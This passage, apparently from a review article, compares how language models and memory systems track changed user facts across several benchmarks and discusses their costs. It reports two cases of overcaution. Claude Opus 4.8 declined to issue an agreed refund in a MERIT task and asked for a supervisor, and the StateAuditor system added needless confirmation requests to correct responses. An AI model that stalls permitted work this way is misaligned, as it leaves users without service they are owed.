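| Direct (state resolution) | Does the user still commute by bike? | Recognizes that this has probably changed |
| False premise (premise resistance) | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan their bike maintenance? | Challenges the assumption |
| Ordinary request (implicit policy adaptation) | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

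The next table averages the two halves of the benchmark. The row for Claude comes from the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| System | Direct | False premise | Ordinary request | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8% | 9.5% | 39.5% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
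| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 6.5% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The first five rows show language models reading the history directly. The last four show memory systems, which all used GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with the GPT-4o-mini row. The models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

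Systems had the most trouble with questions that assumed an outdated fact. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered correctly that a fact had changed, but it answered most questions that assumed the old value as if that value were still true. LightMem, a memory system, made the same mistake with a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin. It correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle, but gave Seattle advice when a question assumed that they did. For the second question, its search ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth.

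LightMem's search found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions, so missing evidence explains only some of its failures. The larger problem came earlier, when the new remark arrived. The old remark was among the three closest stored entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

Other systems respond to false premises by declining to answer. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that three memory systems corrected only 15% to 35% of the false premises in its questions, and that most of their failures were abstentions. The difference may arise because the premises in *STALE* used to be true, so the memory contains a statement that supports them.

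Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a scorpion driven indoors by dry heat. This is meant to show that they no longer live there, but they could be on holiday. The marking partly allows for this, because a response to the direct question only has to indicate that the old fact may no longer hold. The scores for responses to ordinary requests are probably a little low. In a check of 80 of these responses, the automatic judge rejected 7 of the 42 that people accepted and accepted none that people rejected.

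### Searching for what a change affects

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, sorts facts into ten areas of life, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport", and into slots within each area, such as the current way of commuting. When a session arrives, a model extracts the changes and predicts which other areas they could affect. It then examines the stored facts in those areas, along with a limited selection from the rest, and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the current value as unknown.

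If a user reports a broken leg, CUPMem would therefore consider their commute as well as their health. It can mark the assumption that they cycle to work as unsafe, even though they haven't said how they now get there. CUPMem checks the assumptions in later questions against these marks, which explains its high score on questions with false premises.

CUPMem did much worse on ordinary requests, where Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it without any memory system. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and it has no proper place to store a fact that fits none of its predefined slots. Later results for CUPMem vary widely. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, rebuilt it with a different model and measured 51.7% on the benchmark. *TRACE* (2026) reports 81.7% on 20 of the scenarios in which one fact affects another.

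Ordinary requests are hard partly because a response can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas may assume that the user still lives in Seattle without naming the city. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), GPT-5.5 checked draft responses for outdated assumptions. It found them in 88% of the relevant drafts for direct questions, 100% for false premises and only 38% for ordinary requests.

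Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also works in the other direction, listing the facts that have changed and checking the draft against each one. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts from retrieved text, the score on the full benchmark rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. But the checks take about six extra model calls per question, and the system rewrote 80% of the responses that had nothing wrong with them, mostly to ask the user for needless confirmation. A version that only repaired outdated assumptions scored 72.3% and rewrote 3% of such responses, which looks like the better choice for most assistants.

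Some implied changes are also temporary. A leg heals, and the user may go back to cycling without announcing it. Each scenario in *STALE* has only one change, and its questions come while that change still applies, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can return to the earlier value. (ChatGPT's background rewriting deals with a simpler case, in which a planned trip becomes a past one.)

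### Facts that depend on other facts

A memory system could also record the connections between facts in advance, but few systems handle such connections well. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of 100 scripted histories, includes questions in which a stated rule determines how one change affects another fact. For example, a user might say that they take the train whenever they work in the city office, and later mention that they have moved to that office. Six memory systems answered an average of 2.9% of these questions correctly. When a change made another fact uncertain and no rule supplied a new value, they recognized the uncertainty 1.4% of the time.

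Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, represent memories as a graph with two kinds of link. A "supports" link runs from a fact to a conclusion that rests on it, and a "used by" link runs from that conclusion to a decision based on it. Suppose that a user who lives in Sydney moves to San Francisco:

| Memory | How the change reaches it | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Sydney | The user's new statement replaces it | Superseded |
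| The ferry is the quickest way to work | "Supports" link from the home city | Needs verification |
| Decided to buy a monthly ferry pass | "Used by" link from the ferry's speed | Historical only |
| Is allergic to peanuts | No link | Active |

Search favors active memories for questions about the present and the older ones for questions about the past. If two chains of links reach the same memory, it takes whichever state comes later in this order: active, needs verification, historical only, superseded. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held.

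PACMI doesn't find the links itself. In its test of 100 cases, people had already annotated the links, and the correct states followed directly from the annotations. PACMI found every affected memory, but as Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this result shows only that the software follows links correctly.

PACMI's answers are more informative. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of that advantage came from a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Without the check, PACMI failed on 50 of the 100 false-premise questions instead of 3. When it didn't follow the links, its total errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the answering model saw up to five records at a time, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. Links should matter more in a large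 store, where a search may miss some of the affected memories.

The test also shows that erasing old facts makes questions about the past harder to answer. A system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of these questions correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues try to recover the links from the conversation. Their system, StateGraph, first picks out pairs of facts that might be connected, then asks a model whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true. For example, a user who books a Friday afternoon flight is no longer free then, so the assistant shouldn't schedule a 3 p.m. review. The first step found 62.5% of the true links, so the model never checked the rest.

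They tested StateGraph on 40 cases with consequences one or more steps away from the original change. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of affected facts that a system found with the share of its findings that were right:

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Zep | 67.4 | 50.3 | 34.6 |
| Full-context reading | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
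| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

The exact gaps mean little, because each column has 10 to 15 cases, all written by StateGraph's developers. The decline with distance is more believable, because a new remark rarely resembles a fact three steps away. *ConvMemory v3* likewise found that checking each memory only against the new statement caught 6% to 11% of the outdated memories in artificial chains, while following learned links caught 68% to 80%.

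A change to one fact does not always make the facts linked to it outdated. A user who leaves Sydney, for example, may keep the same job and work remotely. StateGraph therefore leaves a fact current if other evidence supports it, and marks it as uncertain if the link is weak. Replacing these rules with one that marked every linked fact as outdated raised the rate of wrongly invalidated facts from 5.2% to 25.0%.

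### Taking back an update

Suppose the course for the 25:50 run was too short, and the user says only that the time doesn't count. Their best time is 27:12 again, although nobody has restated it. Qin and Lu tested this in 140 cases with household objects like those in their revision chains. In each case, an update moved an object, and a later line withdrew that update as an error without naming the original location. Either no other updates or 32 came between the mistaken update and its withdrawal.

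The table shows how often each system returned to the original location, counting only cases in which it had first accepted the mistaken update:

| System | No updates between | 32 updates between |
|---|---|---|
| P-Mem | 100% | 100% |
| P-Mem with replaced values erased | 0% | 0% |
| Ten retrieved lines of original text | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

P-Mem links each value to the one it replaced, so when a change is withdrawn, it can follow the link back and make the earlier value current again. A second withdrawal would take it back one more step. When P-Mem erased replaced values, recovery was impossible by design, because the original location appeared nowhere else.

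The comparison with the original text is closer. With no updates in between, the difference is about three cases. With 32 updates, the model reading the text failed in 11 of 137 cases, and in 9 of those it gave the withdrawn location. The lines it read were again undated and unsorted, so better ordering might well have prevented some of the errors.

Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, still had the original location in every case but never restored it as the current one. (The second figure for Graphiti rests on only 16 cases, because it rarely recorded the mistaken update when many others followed.) When the mistaken update arrived, Graphiti gave the original fact an end date. It has no operation that removes an end date, so it stored the withdrawal as another fact and left the original marked as over. A developer could add the missing operation, since the store already holds the necessary information.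 *TEPA* (2026) describes a store with such an operation, which can make a revoked memory active again.

Mem0 also recovered a few of the original locations, but only from copies that happened to survive in its store.

These withdrawals were plainly worded and always concerned the object's newest location. A user might instead withdraw an older value, for example by saying that a time of 26:30 was wrong after they had run 25:50. The current value should then stay at 25:50.

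*ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's entire memory to an earlier version rather than restoring a single fact. That would help if many entries had gone wrong at once, but going back to the day before the 25:50 run would also undo any change of address recorded since then. Neither kind of restoration reverses what the assistant has already done with a wrong fact. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback the rarest capability in persistent memory and finds that systems able to undo outside effects, such as a payment, are rarer still.

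### Two reports that disagree

Sometimes nobody knows yet which value is right. If two colleagues name different rooms for the same meeting, the later message isn't necessarily a correction. Qin and Lu gave systems two reports that placed an object in different locations, with nothing to show which was newer or more reliable. The systems then received eight unrelated updates, followed by a check that established the object's location.

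P-Mem recorded both locations as contested in all 140 cases and reported the conflict whenever someone asked before the check. After the check, it answered 97.9% of the questions correctly. A model reading the original text identified the conflict in 96.4% of cases but gave the right location after the check in only 57.1%. If the lines in that text were undated and unsorted, as in the retraction test, better ordering might narrow the gap.

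Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases. Its answers before the check matched the eventual truth half the time, which is no better than chance. After the check it was right in 39.3% of cases, so the problem with guessing early persisted.

Whether the system should guess or ask the user depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *c* be the harm from a wrong answer and *a* the inconvenience of asking, measured on the same scale. Guessing between two equally likely values does *c*/2 harm on average, so asking is better when *a* is less than *c*/2. A quick question is usually worthwhile before directing someone to a building, but perhaps not before recommending a film. Keeping both values also lets the system wait for evidence, much as an operation in an agent log stays pending until a later line confirms it.

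The two reports often aren't equally likely to be right, because they come from different kinds of source. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests this with a user's profile, planner, self-reports, activity log and device log. People may do less than they planned, and a profile can be out of date, so a system has to learn how far to trust each source and decline to answer when the evidence is too weak. If this morning's planner entry shows a 10 km run and the user's watch recorded 6 km, the watch is probably right, whichever entry was saved last.

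### Counts that look like updates

A system can also treat information as replaced when it still applies. Qin and Lu's pruning of "superseded" messages removed films that counted towards a total. Of the 500 LongMemEval questions, 92 required combining several values, and pruning cut the number of correct answers to these from 27 (29.3%) to 14 (15.2%).

Because the method compares messages in pairs, occasional mistakes add up. Five messages about films make ten pairs. If the model wrongly marks one message as replacing the other in 10% of pairs, and the errors are independent, all five messages are kept only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

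Letting a model decide when to prune based on the question prevented this loss only if the model was good enough. Accuracy on the combining questions stayed at 29.3% with the 35-billion-parameter model but fell to 22.8% with the 4-billion-parameter one.

A store that settles values when statements arrive can't use the question as a guide, so it needs a rule in advance for which facts can have several values at once. P-Mem allows only one current value per key, which suits a personal best but would hide earlier films if they all shared a key. CUPMem labels each slot as single or multiple, so a new home city can replace the old one while a new skill is added to the existing list.

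The label still doesn't determine how to read each statement. "I've seen twelve of them now" replaces an earlier total of ten, but "I saw two more" has to be added to it. *MemConflict* (Tao et al., 2026) also treats conditional conflicts as a separate category from changes over time. A student may have one address during term and another in the holidays, and neither replaces the other.

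## Context windows and memory stores compared directly

When one capable model answers LongMemEval's update questions both ways, full-context reading does about as well as the better memory stores. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFact*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, either the complete S history or only the text that a memory system had selected. The table shows six of their eleven conditions. (Memora here is a memory system that happens to share its name with the benchmark by Uddin and colleagues.)

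| What the model read | Tokens per question | Correct updates, of 78 | All 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 103,726 | 71 (91.0%) | 83.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 1,965 | 47 (60.3%) | 49.0% |
| Mem0 | 1,192 | 71 (91.0%) | 76.8% |
| EMem | 1,168 | 72 (92.3%) | 87.2% |
| Memora | 13,588 | 74 (94.9%) | 89.2% |
| ContextFact | 2,854 | 73 (93.6%) | 91.0% |

Memora answered three more questions correctly than full-context reading did, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if Memora got three questions right that full-context reading missed, and missed none that full-context reading got right, an exact test would give p = 0.25. The full history contained both the old and the new value, plus about 100,000 tokens of other text, and the model still chose correctly 71 times out of 78. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, often failed at that choice when given only four statements.

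Full-context reading trailed ContextFact by more on other kinds of question. It scored 75.2% to ContextFact's 83.5% on questions that combine several sessions, and 77.4% to 88.7% on questions about time. Mem0 matched full-context reading on updates but answered only 8 of 56 questions about what the assistant had said, presumably because it stored little besides facts about the user.

The strongest models score even higher. In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), Alibaba's report on its own agent, Claude Opus 5 read the whole history and answered 97.1% of LongMemEval's questions correctly. Kimi K3 scored 95.4%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 94.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.2%. Zhu and Wu report 95.6% for their company's store, so the best full-context score is at least as high.

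Alibaba gives no separate score for updates, but the overall score limits how low it can be. Opus 5 scored 97.11% on 500 questions, which means about 14 wrong answers. (That percentage doesn't match a whole number out of 500, so a few answers are probably missing from the count.) If all 14 errors were on the 78 update questions, Opus 5 would still have got 64 of them right (82%). If the errors were spread evenly, it would have got about 76 right. At this length, then, a strong model doesn't need a store to keep up with facts that have changed once, though a store may still be worth having because it costs less.

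### Why full-context scores differ by 70 points

Other studies report much lower scores for full-context reading on the same benchmark. In Qin and Lu's tests with Qwen3-4B, full-context reading scored 27.0% on all 500 questions, while the memory stores scored 39.4% to 52.6%. But on the 75 questions about replaced facts, full-context reading scored 40.0%, slightly more than Mem0's 37.3%.

He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, ran both designs on three models. They compared full-context reading with eleven memory systems and with retrieval from the original conversations, in which the model could search twice. Their scores cover all question types:

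| Model | Full history | Retrieval, two rounds | Best of 11 memory systems | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 92.8% |

Model strength explains much of the disagreement. Qwen3.5-4B is newer than Qwen3-4B but about the same size, and it scored more than twice as high with the full history. The advantage of retrieval also shrank from 13.6 points with the 4B model to 6 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three. The Luna comparison is less certain because He and colleagues tested retrieval and memory systems with Luna on 100 questions, while some of Luna's other scores, such as 92.8%, can't come from a set of 100.

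The test set-up also matters. Qwen3.6-27B is newer than the Qwen3.5-27B that Huang and colleagues used, yet it scored 15 points lower with the full history. It reached only 84.6% even with the irrelevant sessions removed, so something other than length limited its score. The cause could be the prompt, the reasoning settings or the judge. Yadav measured 92.8% on full S histories with a later model of the same size, Qwen 3.8 27B.

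The scores for plain retrieval vary just as much. The single-round version from He and colleagues scored 77.6% with their 27B model, while plain retrieval from Huang and colleagues scored 49.0% with theirs, although both appear to have read about 2,000 tokens. A weak version of either design can make the other look good, so a comparison is informative only to the extent that both are implemented well.

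Some of the lowest full-context scores are hard to interpret for this reason. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) reports 22.2% with a model that accepts 138,000 tokens, but it capped the input somewhat below that, so the longest histories may not have fitted. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) reports between 19.2% and 38.0% for four families of open models. Mistral scored 19.2% with the full history and 66.4% with only the recent part, while the other three scored 16% or less with the recent part. The evidence is spread through the history, so the recent part should seldom be enough, and Mistral's result suggests a problem with one of the conditions.

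The memory systems in *Memory Tax* did worse than plain retrieval partly because they rewrote the conversations. One user said that a laptop backpack "arrived on 1/20", but a system called SimpleMem recorded that the user started using it on 20 January. Another user mentioned that 500 points earn a $5 discount, but the extracted fact left out the $5. A model reading the original conversation can see the correct date and amount.

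### Histories near the limit of the window

The balance changes when histories get much longer. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* tested models on BEAM, whose conversations run from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Opus 5 could read up to a million tokens, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 256,000. If a history was longer, the researchers cut off the oldest part. The same Qwen model also answered with a memory store that had processed the whole history:

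| Test | Opus 5, full context | Qwen 27B, full context | Qwen 27B, with store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 97.1% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 82.2% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| BEAM, 500,000 tokens | 73.6% | 43.7% (cut) | 71.4% |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | 54.8% | 40.8% (cut) | 74.0% |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | 20.5% (cut) | 23.1% (cut) | 65.5% |

The store made almost no difference to the Qwen model at the two shorter lengths. From 500,000 tokens on, it produced large gains, mostly by giving the model text that was otherwise missing from its input, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the model reads.

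The comparison with Opus 5 is more useful. At 500,000 tokens, Opus 5 could read the whole history and scored about the same as the smaller model with a store. At a million, it could still read all or nearly all of the history, but it scored 19 points lower. A model can therefore become unreliable at reading a history before the history outgrows its context window.

With these models, a memory store starts to give more accurate answers than the context window somewhere between 500,000 and a million tokens. That range could be different for updates alone, because BEAM also tests many other abilities, such as summarizing and following instructions. Its scores also give partial credit, and Alibaba built the store it was testing.

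### Notes that the model keeps itself

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) reports the clearest advantage for full-context reading, compared with a very restricted kind of memory. In the restricted setup, a model reads one session at a time and then rewrites its notes, which can hold at most 300 characters, or about 50 words. It never rereads a session and answers from the notes alone.

On the 78 update questions, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it read the full text and 77% when it worked from its notes. It got 13 questions right only with the full text and one only with the notes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). GPT-4.1 scored 91% with the full text and 64% with notes, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 82% and 63%.

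Patel used the evidence-only setting, with about two sessions per question, so the 92% does not measure performance on a long history. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 91% with 104,000 tokens is better evidence of how strong models perform on long histories. Patel also works for Vrin, a memory company with a commercial interest in showing that memory is an unsolved problem.

Most of the errors came from losing a fact or failing to overwrite it. For example, when asked how many Korean restaurants the user had tried, one model answered that the user hadn't mentioned any. That wrong answer is less misleading than an outdated number would be. Patel doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were outdated.

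A second test used GPT-4.1-mini and 25 questions. When the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48, accuracy with 300-character notes fell from 68% to 28%. Patel then allowed notes of about 7,150 characters, but accuracy stayed at 28% because four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong.

Twenty-five questions are too few to support Patel's conclusion that a bigger memory doesn't help. I calculate roughly that the result is compatible with a true change of about 22 points in either direction. More space might also do little to prevent the gradual loss from repeated rewriting, which affects MemGPT's summaries too. If 16 sessions follow the update and each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing it, 68% would fall to about 30% (0.68 × 0.95¹⁶), however much space the notes had. The experiment doesn't compare the two designs on 48-session histories because Patel didn't test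 full-context reading at that length.

Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep better notes. It practised on 2,000 artificial histories and received a reward when its answer gave the current value. Its score on the real update questions rose from 7 of 78 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This six-question gain comes from a single training run, and the marking program was lenient, accepting "25 minutes" when the reference answer is "25 minutes and 50 seconds". By the end of training, the model earned 97% of the available reward on the artificial histories, so harder practice material might teach it more.

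### Acting on an updated fact

Self-written notes did much better in a test with shorter histories. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that checks whether an agent acts on the latest value. In one kind of task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one conversation and change the amount in a second. The customer returns for the refund in a third conversation, which doesn't mention the amount, and a program checks the refund the agent makes.

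Mishra and Mishra tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates on updated facts across the nine combinations of model and field:

| What the agent has | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier conversations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A summary, rewritten after each conversation | 0.80 | 1.00 |
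| A fact store, updated on writing | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Embedding retrieval | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| No memory | 0.00 | 0.05 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote all the summaries as well as the notes whose score fell to 28% in Patel's longer test, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. MERIT's histories have only four to six short conversations, which state the facts fairly plainly, and its summaries could be longer than 300 characters.

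Short histories also make full-context reading look better than it is. In the version where Mishra and Mishra measured costs, a task used only about 2,900 tokens with all earlier conversations included. Even so, in an earlier set of runs, GPT-4.1-mini with full context completed only 60% of the customer-support tasks that required combining several facts.

Retrieval did badly mainly because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. In those earlier runs, retrieval returned the latest value in 55 tasks on updated facts, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The automatic check missed some values that the agent had reformatted, so the true number is probably a little higher. The results were also erratic. Three runs of the same retrieval system on customer-support tasks, with different random seeds, scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75.

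Combining retrieval with the fact store did worse than the fact store alone in all three fields, because the retrieved text brought back values that the store had replaced. Adding search over old conversations to a store as a backup can therefore make results worse.

Murshed isolated the same effect by comparing two stores that returned the same statement first for all 468 questions. One kept only the latest version of each fact, while the other kept every version, so old values could fill the remaining places in the results. When the statements had no dates, accuracy differed between the stores by 29.5 points for one of the models reading them and 65.6 points for the other. Sorting the retrieved statements newest first doesn't fully solve the problem, since one of the two models gave worse answers with that order than with the original one.

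In a smaller check, newer models still showed the weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every customer-support task on updated facts when given the full history, a summary or the fact store, but only 75% of them with embedding retrieval.

Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 75%, but with the full history. It quoted the right amounts, so it hadn't forgotten them, but it declined to pay. It said the only record of the new amount was its own earlier message repeating what the customer had said, and it asked for a supervisor to confirm. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since a dishonest customer could raise a refund in the same way. A test that counts only completed tasks can therefore record caution as a memory failure.

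### When old memories do more harm than good

An agent with outdated memories can do worse than an agent with none. In the main simulation in *TEPA*, an agent chooses a tool for each type of task and remembers what worked. The right tool later changes without notice. After the change, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory and 95.0% for TEPA, which deactivates a memory after repeated evidence against it.

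Overwriting the old memory with the latest success also gave 21.0%. The agent recorded a tool only after it had worked, so the old choice stayed in place until a new one succeeded. A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in these runs. A language model might have noticed the repeated failures and tried something else.

The accompanying analysis gives a simple condition for when memory does harm. Let ξ be the probability that the agent sees an outdated value, η the probability that it follows that value, and b the benefit of the stored information that is still correct, all measured over the same tasks. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory when

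ξ × η > b

If half of the tasks bring up an old value and the agent follows it 40% of the time, the loss is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percentage points. The memory is worth keeping only if the rest of it adds more than that.

For personal facts, this condition will rarely hold. An assistant without memory can't guess a user's 5K time, and Qwen3-4B answered only 4.0% of LongMemEval's questions without any history. Outdated memories are a greater danger when the agent has a reasonable default, such as trying the available tools or following what the user has said today. When preferences were reversed in *TEPA*'s test, the agent without stored memories succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the agent that kept every old preference active.

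### Long lists of changed facts

FactConsolidation, the list of numbered statements that replace one another, puts far more revisions into a short text than LongMemEval does. Qin and Lu ran most designs on it with the same 4-billion-parameter model. The short list has 455 statements (about 6,000 tokens) and the long one 18,332 (about 262,000). "Chain" refers to questions that need several facts in sequence, and the last column gives the stale-answer rate for one-fact questions on the short list:

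| Design | One fact, short | One fact, long | Chain, short | Chain, long | Stale, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in the window | 32% | – | 2% | – | 79.7% |
| MemoryOS | 41% | 16% | 8% | 0% | 39.1% |
| Mem0 | 36% | 30% | 5% | 2% | 43.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 69% | 39% | 11% | 6% | 35.9% |
| Graphiti, 35B extractor | 77% | – | 18% | – | 10.9% |
| Retrieved statements | 71% | 86% | 17% | 9% | 37.5% |
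| The same, numbered and in order | 94% | 90% | 14% | 8% | 6.3% |
| P-Mem | 95% | 88% | 41% | 11% | 4.7% |
| P-Mem, repeated lookups | 96% | 87% | 53% | 29% | 3.1% |

The table has no full-context result for the long list because Qin and Lu cut it to about its last 13,000 tokens, roughly 5% of the total. The 0% they report for it therefore doesn't measure full-context reading. The short list, at 6,000 tokens, fit in full, but the model still gave a stale answer to 79.7% of the questions about changed facts. Length can't be the main reason at that size. As in PI-LLM, a short text full of competing values was enough to make a small model answer wrongly.

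Numbering and sorting the retrieved statements (order tags) had the largest effect on one-fact questions and brought simple retrieval level with P-Mem on both lists. If a user's history consists of clear, separate facts, a developer can therefore get most of the benefit by keeping their order.

A stronger reader also closed the gap. When Qin and Lu replaced the 4B reader with a 35B one, retrieval without order tags rose from 71% to 94% on the short list. The larger model had no dates or numbers, so it must have used some other cue. It may have recognized which statements were true in the real world and inferred that the false ones were the updates. That would work on this benchmark but not on a user's running times.

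In *TEPA*'s test on the short list, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% of one-fact questions correctly when the store kept every statement active and 89.0% when it kept only the latest statement for each fact. Simple overwriting got the same score as TEPA here because the list gives every new value explicitly.

With order tags, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 94% on one-fact questions to 14% on questions that chain facts together. Qin and Lu argue that errors compound, because the model has to find the current version again at each step. But a model that gets each step right 92% of the time would still answer 85% of two-step questions correctly (0.92² ≈ 0.85). Its accuracy would fall to 14% only after about 24 steps.

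The reader's limits explain more of the drop. Qin and Lu also gave the model a perfect store, in which each fact had only its correct value. It still answered only 31% to 39% of the chain questions correctly in a single reading, so old values did not cause most of its errors. Letting the model look up further facts after reading the first ones raised P-Mem's score from 41% to 53%, which supports the same explanation.

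Settling values in advance seems to help with chains. On the short list, P-Mem scored 41% and the ordered statements scored 14%. One likely reason is that the model read twelve items in both cases, so if several are old versions of the same fact, fewer places remain for the other facts in the chain. On the long list, the scores were 11% and 8%, too close to show a clear difference with only 100 questions.

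A larger model helped much less in the experiment with household objects. After eight moves, a 35B model reading the unsorted statements scored 33.6%, compared with 25% for the 4B model. Unlike on FactConsolidation, the larger model couldn't use general knowledge to tell which location was newest.

### What each design costs

Qin and Lu counted 106,000 tokens per question for reading the full context, 3,000 for using retrieved messages, and 700 for using fact records. Writing the fact records took another 157,000 tokens.

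This example converts tokens to dollars at $1 per million. Actual prices vary by model and change often, so developers can multiply the results by the current price per million tokens. Many developers can also use *prompt caching*. The provider stores its processed version of a text for a limited time and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. The example assumes that storing the text adds 25% to its price and that reading it again costs a tenth of the normal price.

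| Total cost at $1 per million tokens | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no caching | $0.106 | $1.06 | $10.60 |
| Full context, always cached | $0.133 | $0.23 | $1.18 |
| Retrieved messages | $0.003 | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Fact records, including writing | $0.158 | $0.16 | $0.23 |

With caching, the fact records become cheaper than full-context reading once

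132,500 + 10,600 × (n − 1) > 157,000 + 700 × n

where n is the number of questions. This first holds at n = 4, compared with n = 2 without caching, so caching delays the break-even point only slightly. Retrieved messages are cheaper than even a cached history from the first question.

These figures leave out the answers themselves, the small cost of computing embeddings, and any later sessions the store has to process. They also count all tokens equally. Part of the 157,000 is text the model writes, which usually costs more than text it reads, so the real break-even points are probably somewhat later.

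Caching saves money only while the provider keeps the stored text. A user who asks ten questions in one sitting may get the lower price for nine of them, but one who asks a question every few days will probably pay full price each time. New messages leave most of the cache usable because they go at the end of the history. Editing a note near the beginning costs more because the provider must then reprocess everything after it. Zhu and Wu make this criticism of Mastra, a system that keeps a log of observations in the window and periodically rewrites it.

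A cheaper model can write the fact records. If it cost a fifth as much as the reader, the total cost of using fact records would match that of using retrieved messages after 14 questions instead of 68. On LoCoMo, Huang and colleagues found that changing the model that wrote the memory shifted accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.1 points for changing the model that read it. But LoCoMo doesn't test updates, and Qin and Lu's 4B extractor missed many updates mentioned in passing, so a developer should test a cheap writer on changed facts before using it.

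A memory store may also let developers use a cheaper model to answer questions. Zhu and Wu tested eight models with their store, and accuracy varied by 3.4 points while the cost per question varied about 30-fold.

MERIT measured actual spending on much shorter histories. A customer-support task that needed only one remembered fact cost $0.00126 with all earlier conversations in context, $0.00066 with the fact store and $0.00046 without memory. In each field, the most economical memory method raised the success rate 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per extra dollar as reading the full context did. These amounts are so small that one wrongly paid refund would outweigh the savings from thousands of tasks.

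The same applies to questions about a user's facts. In Huang and colleagues' test, full-context reading used about 102,000 more tokens per question than plain retrieval and got 24 more of the 78 updates right. At $1 per million tokens, each additional correct answer cost about $0.33. That is cheap if the fact is a delivery address, but perhaps not if it is a 5K time. ContextFact got two more updates right than full-context reading and gave the model 2,854 tokens per question, but it first had to process the whole history to build its memory.
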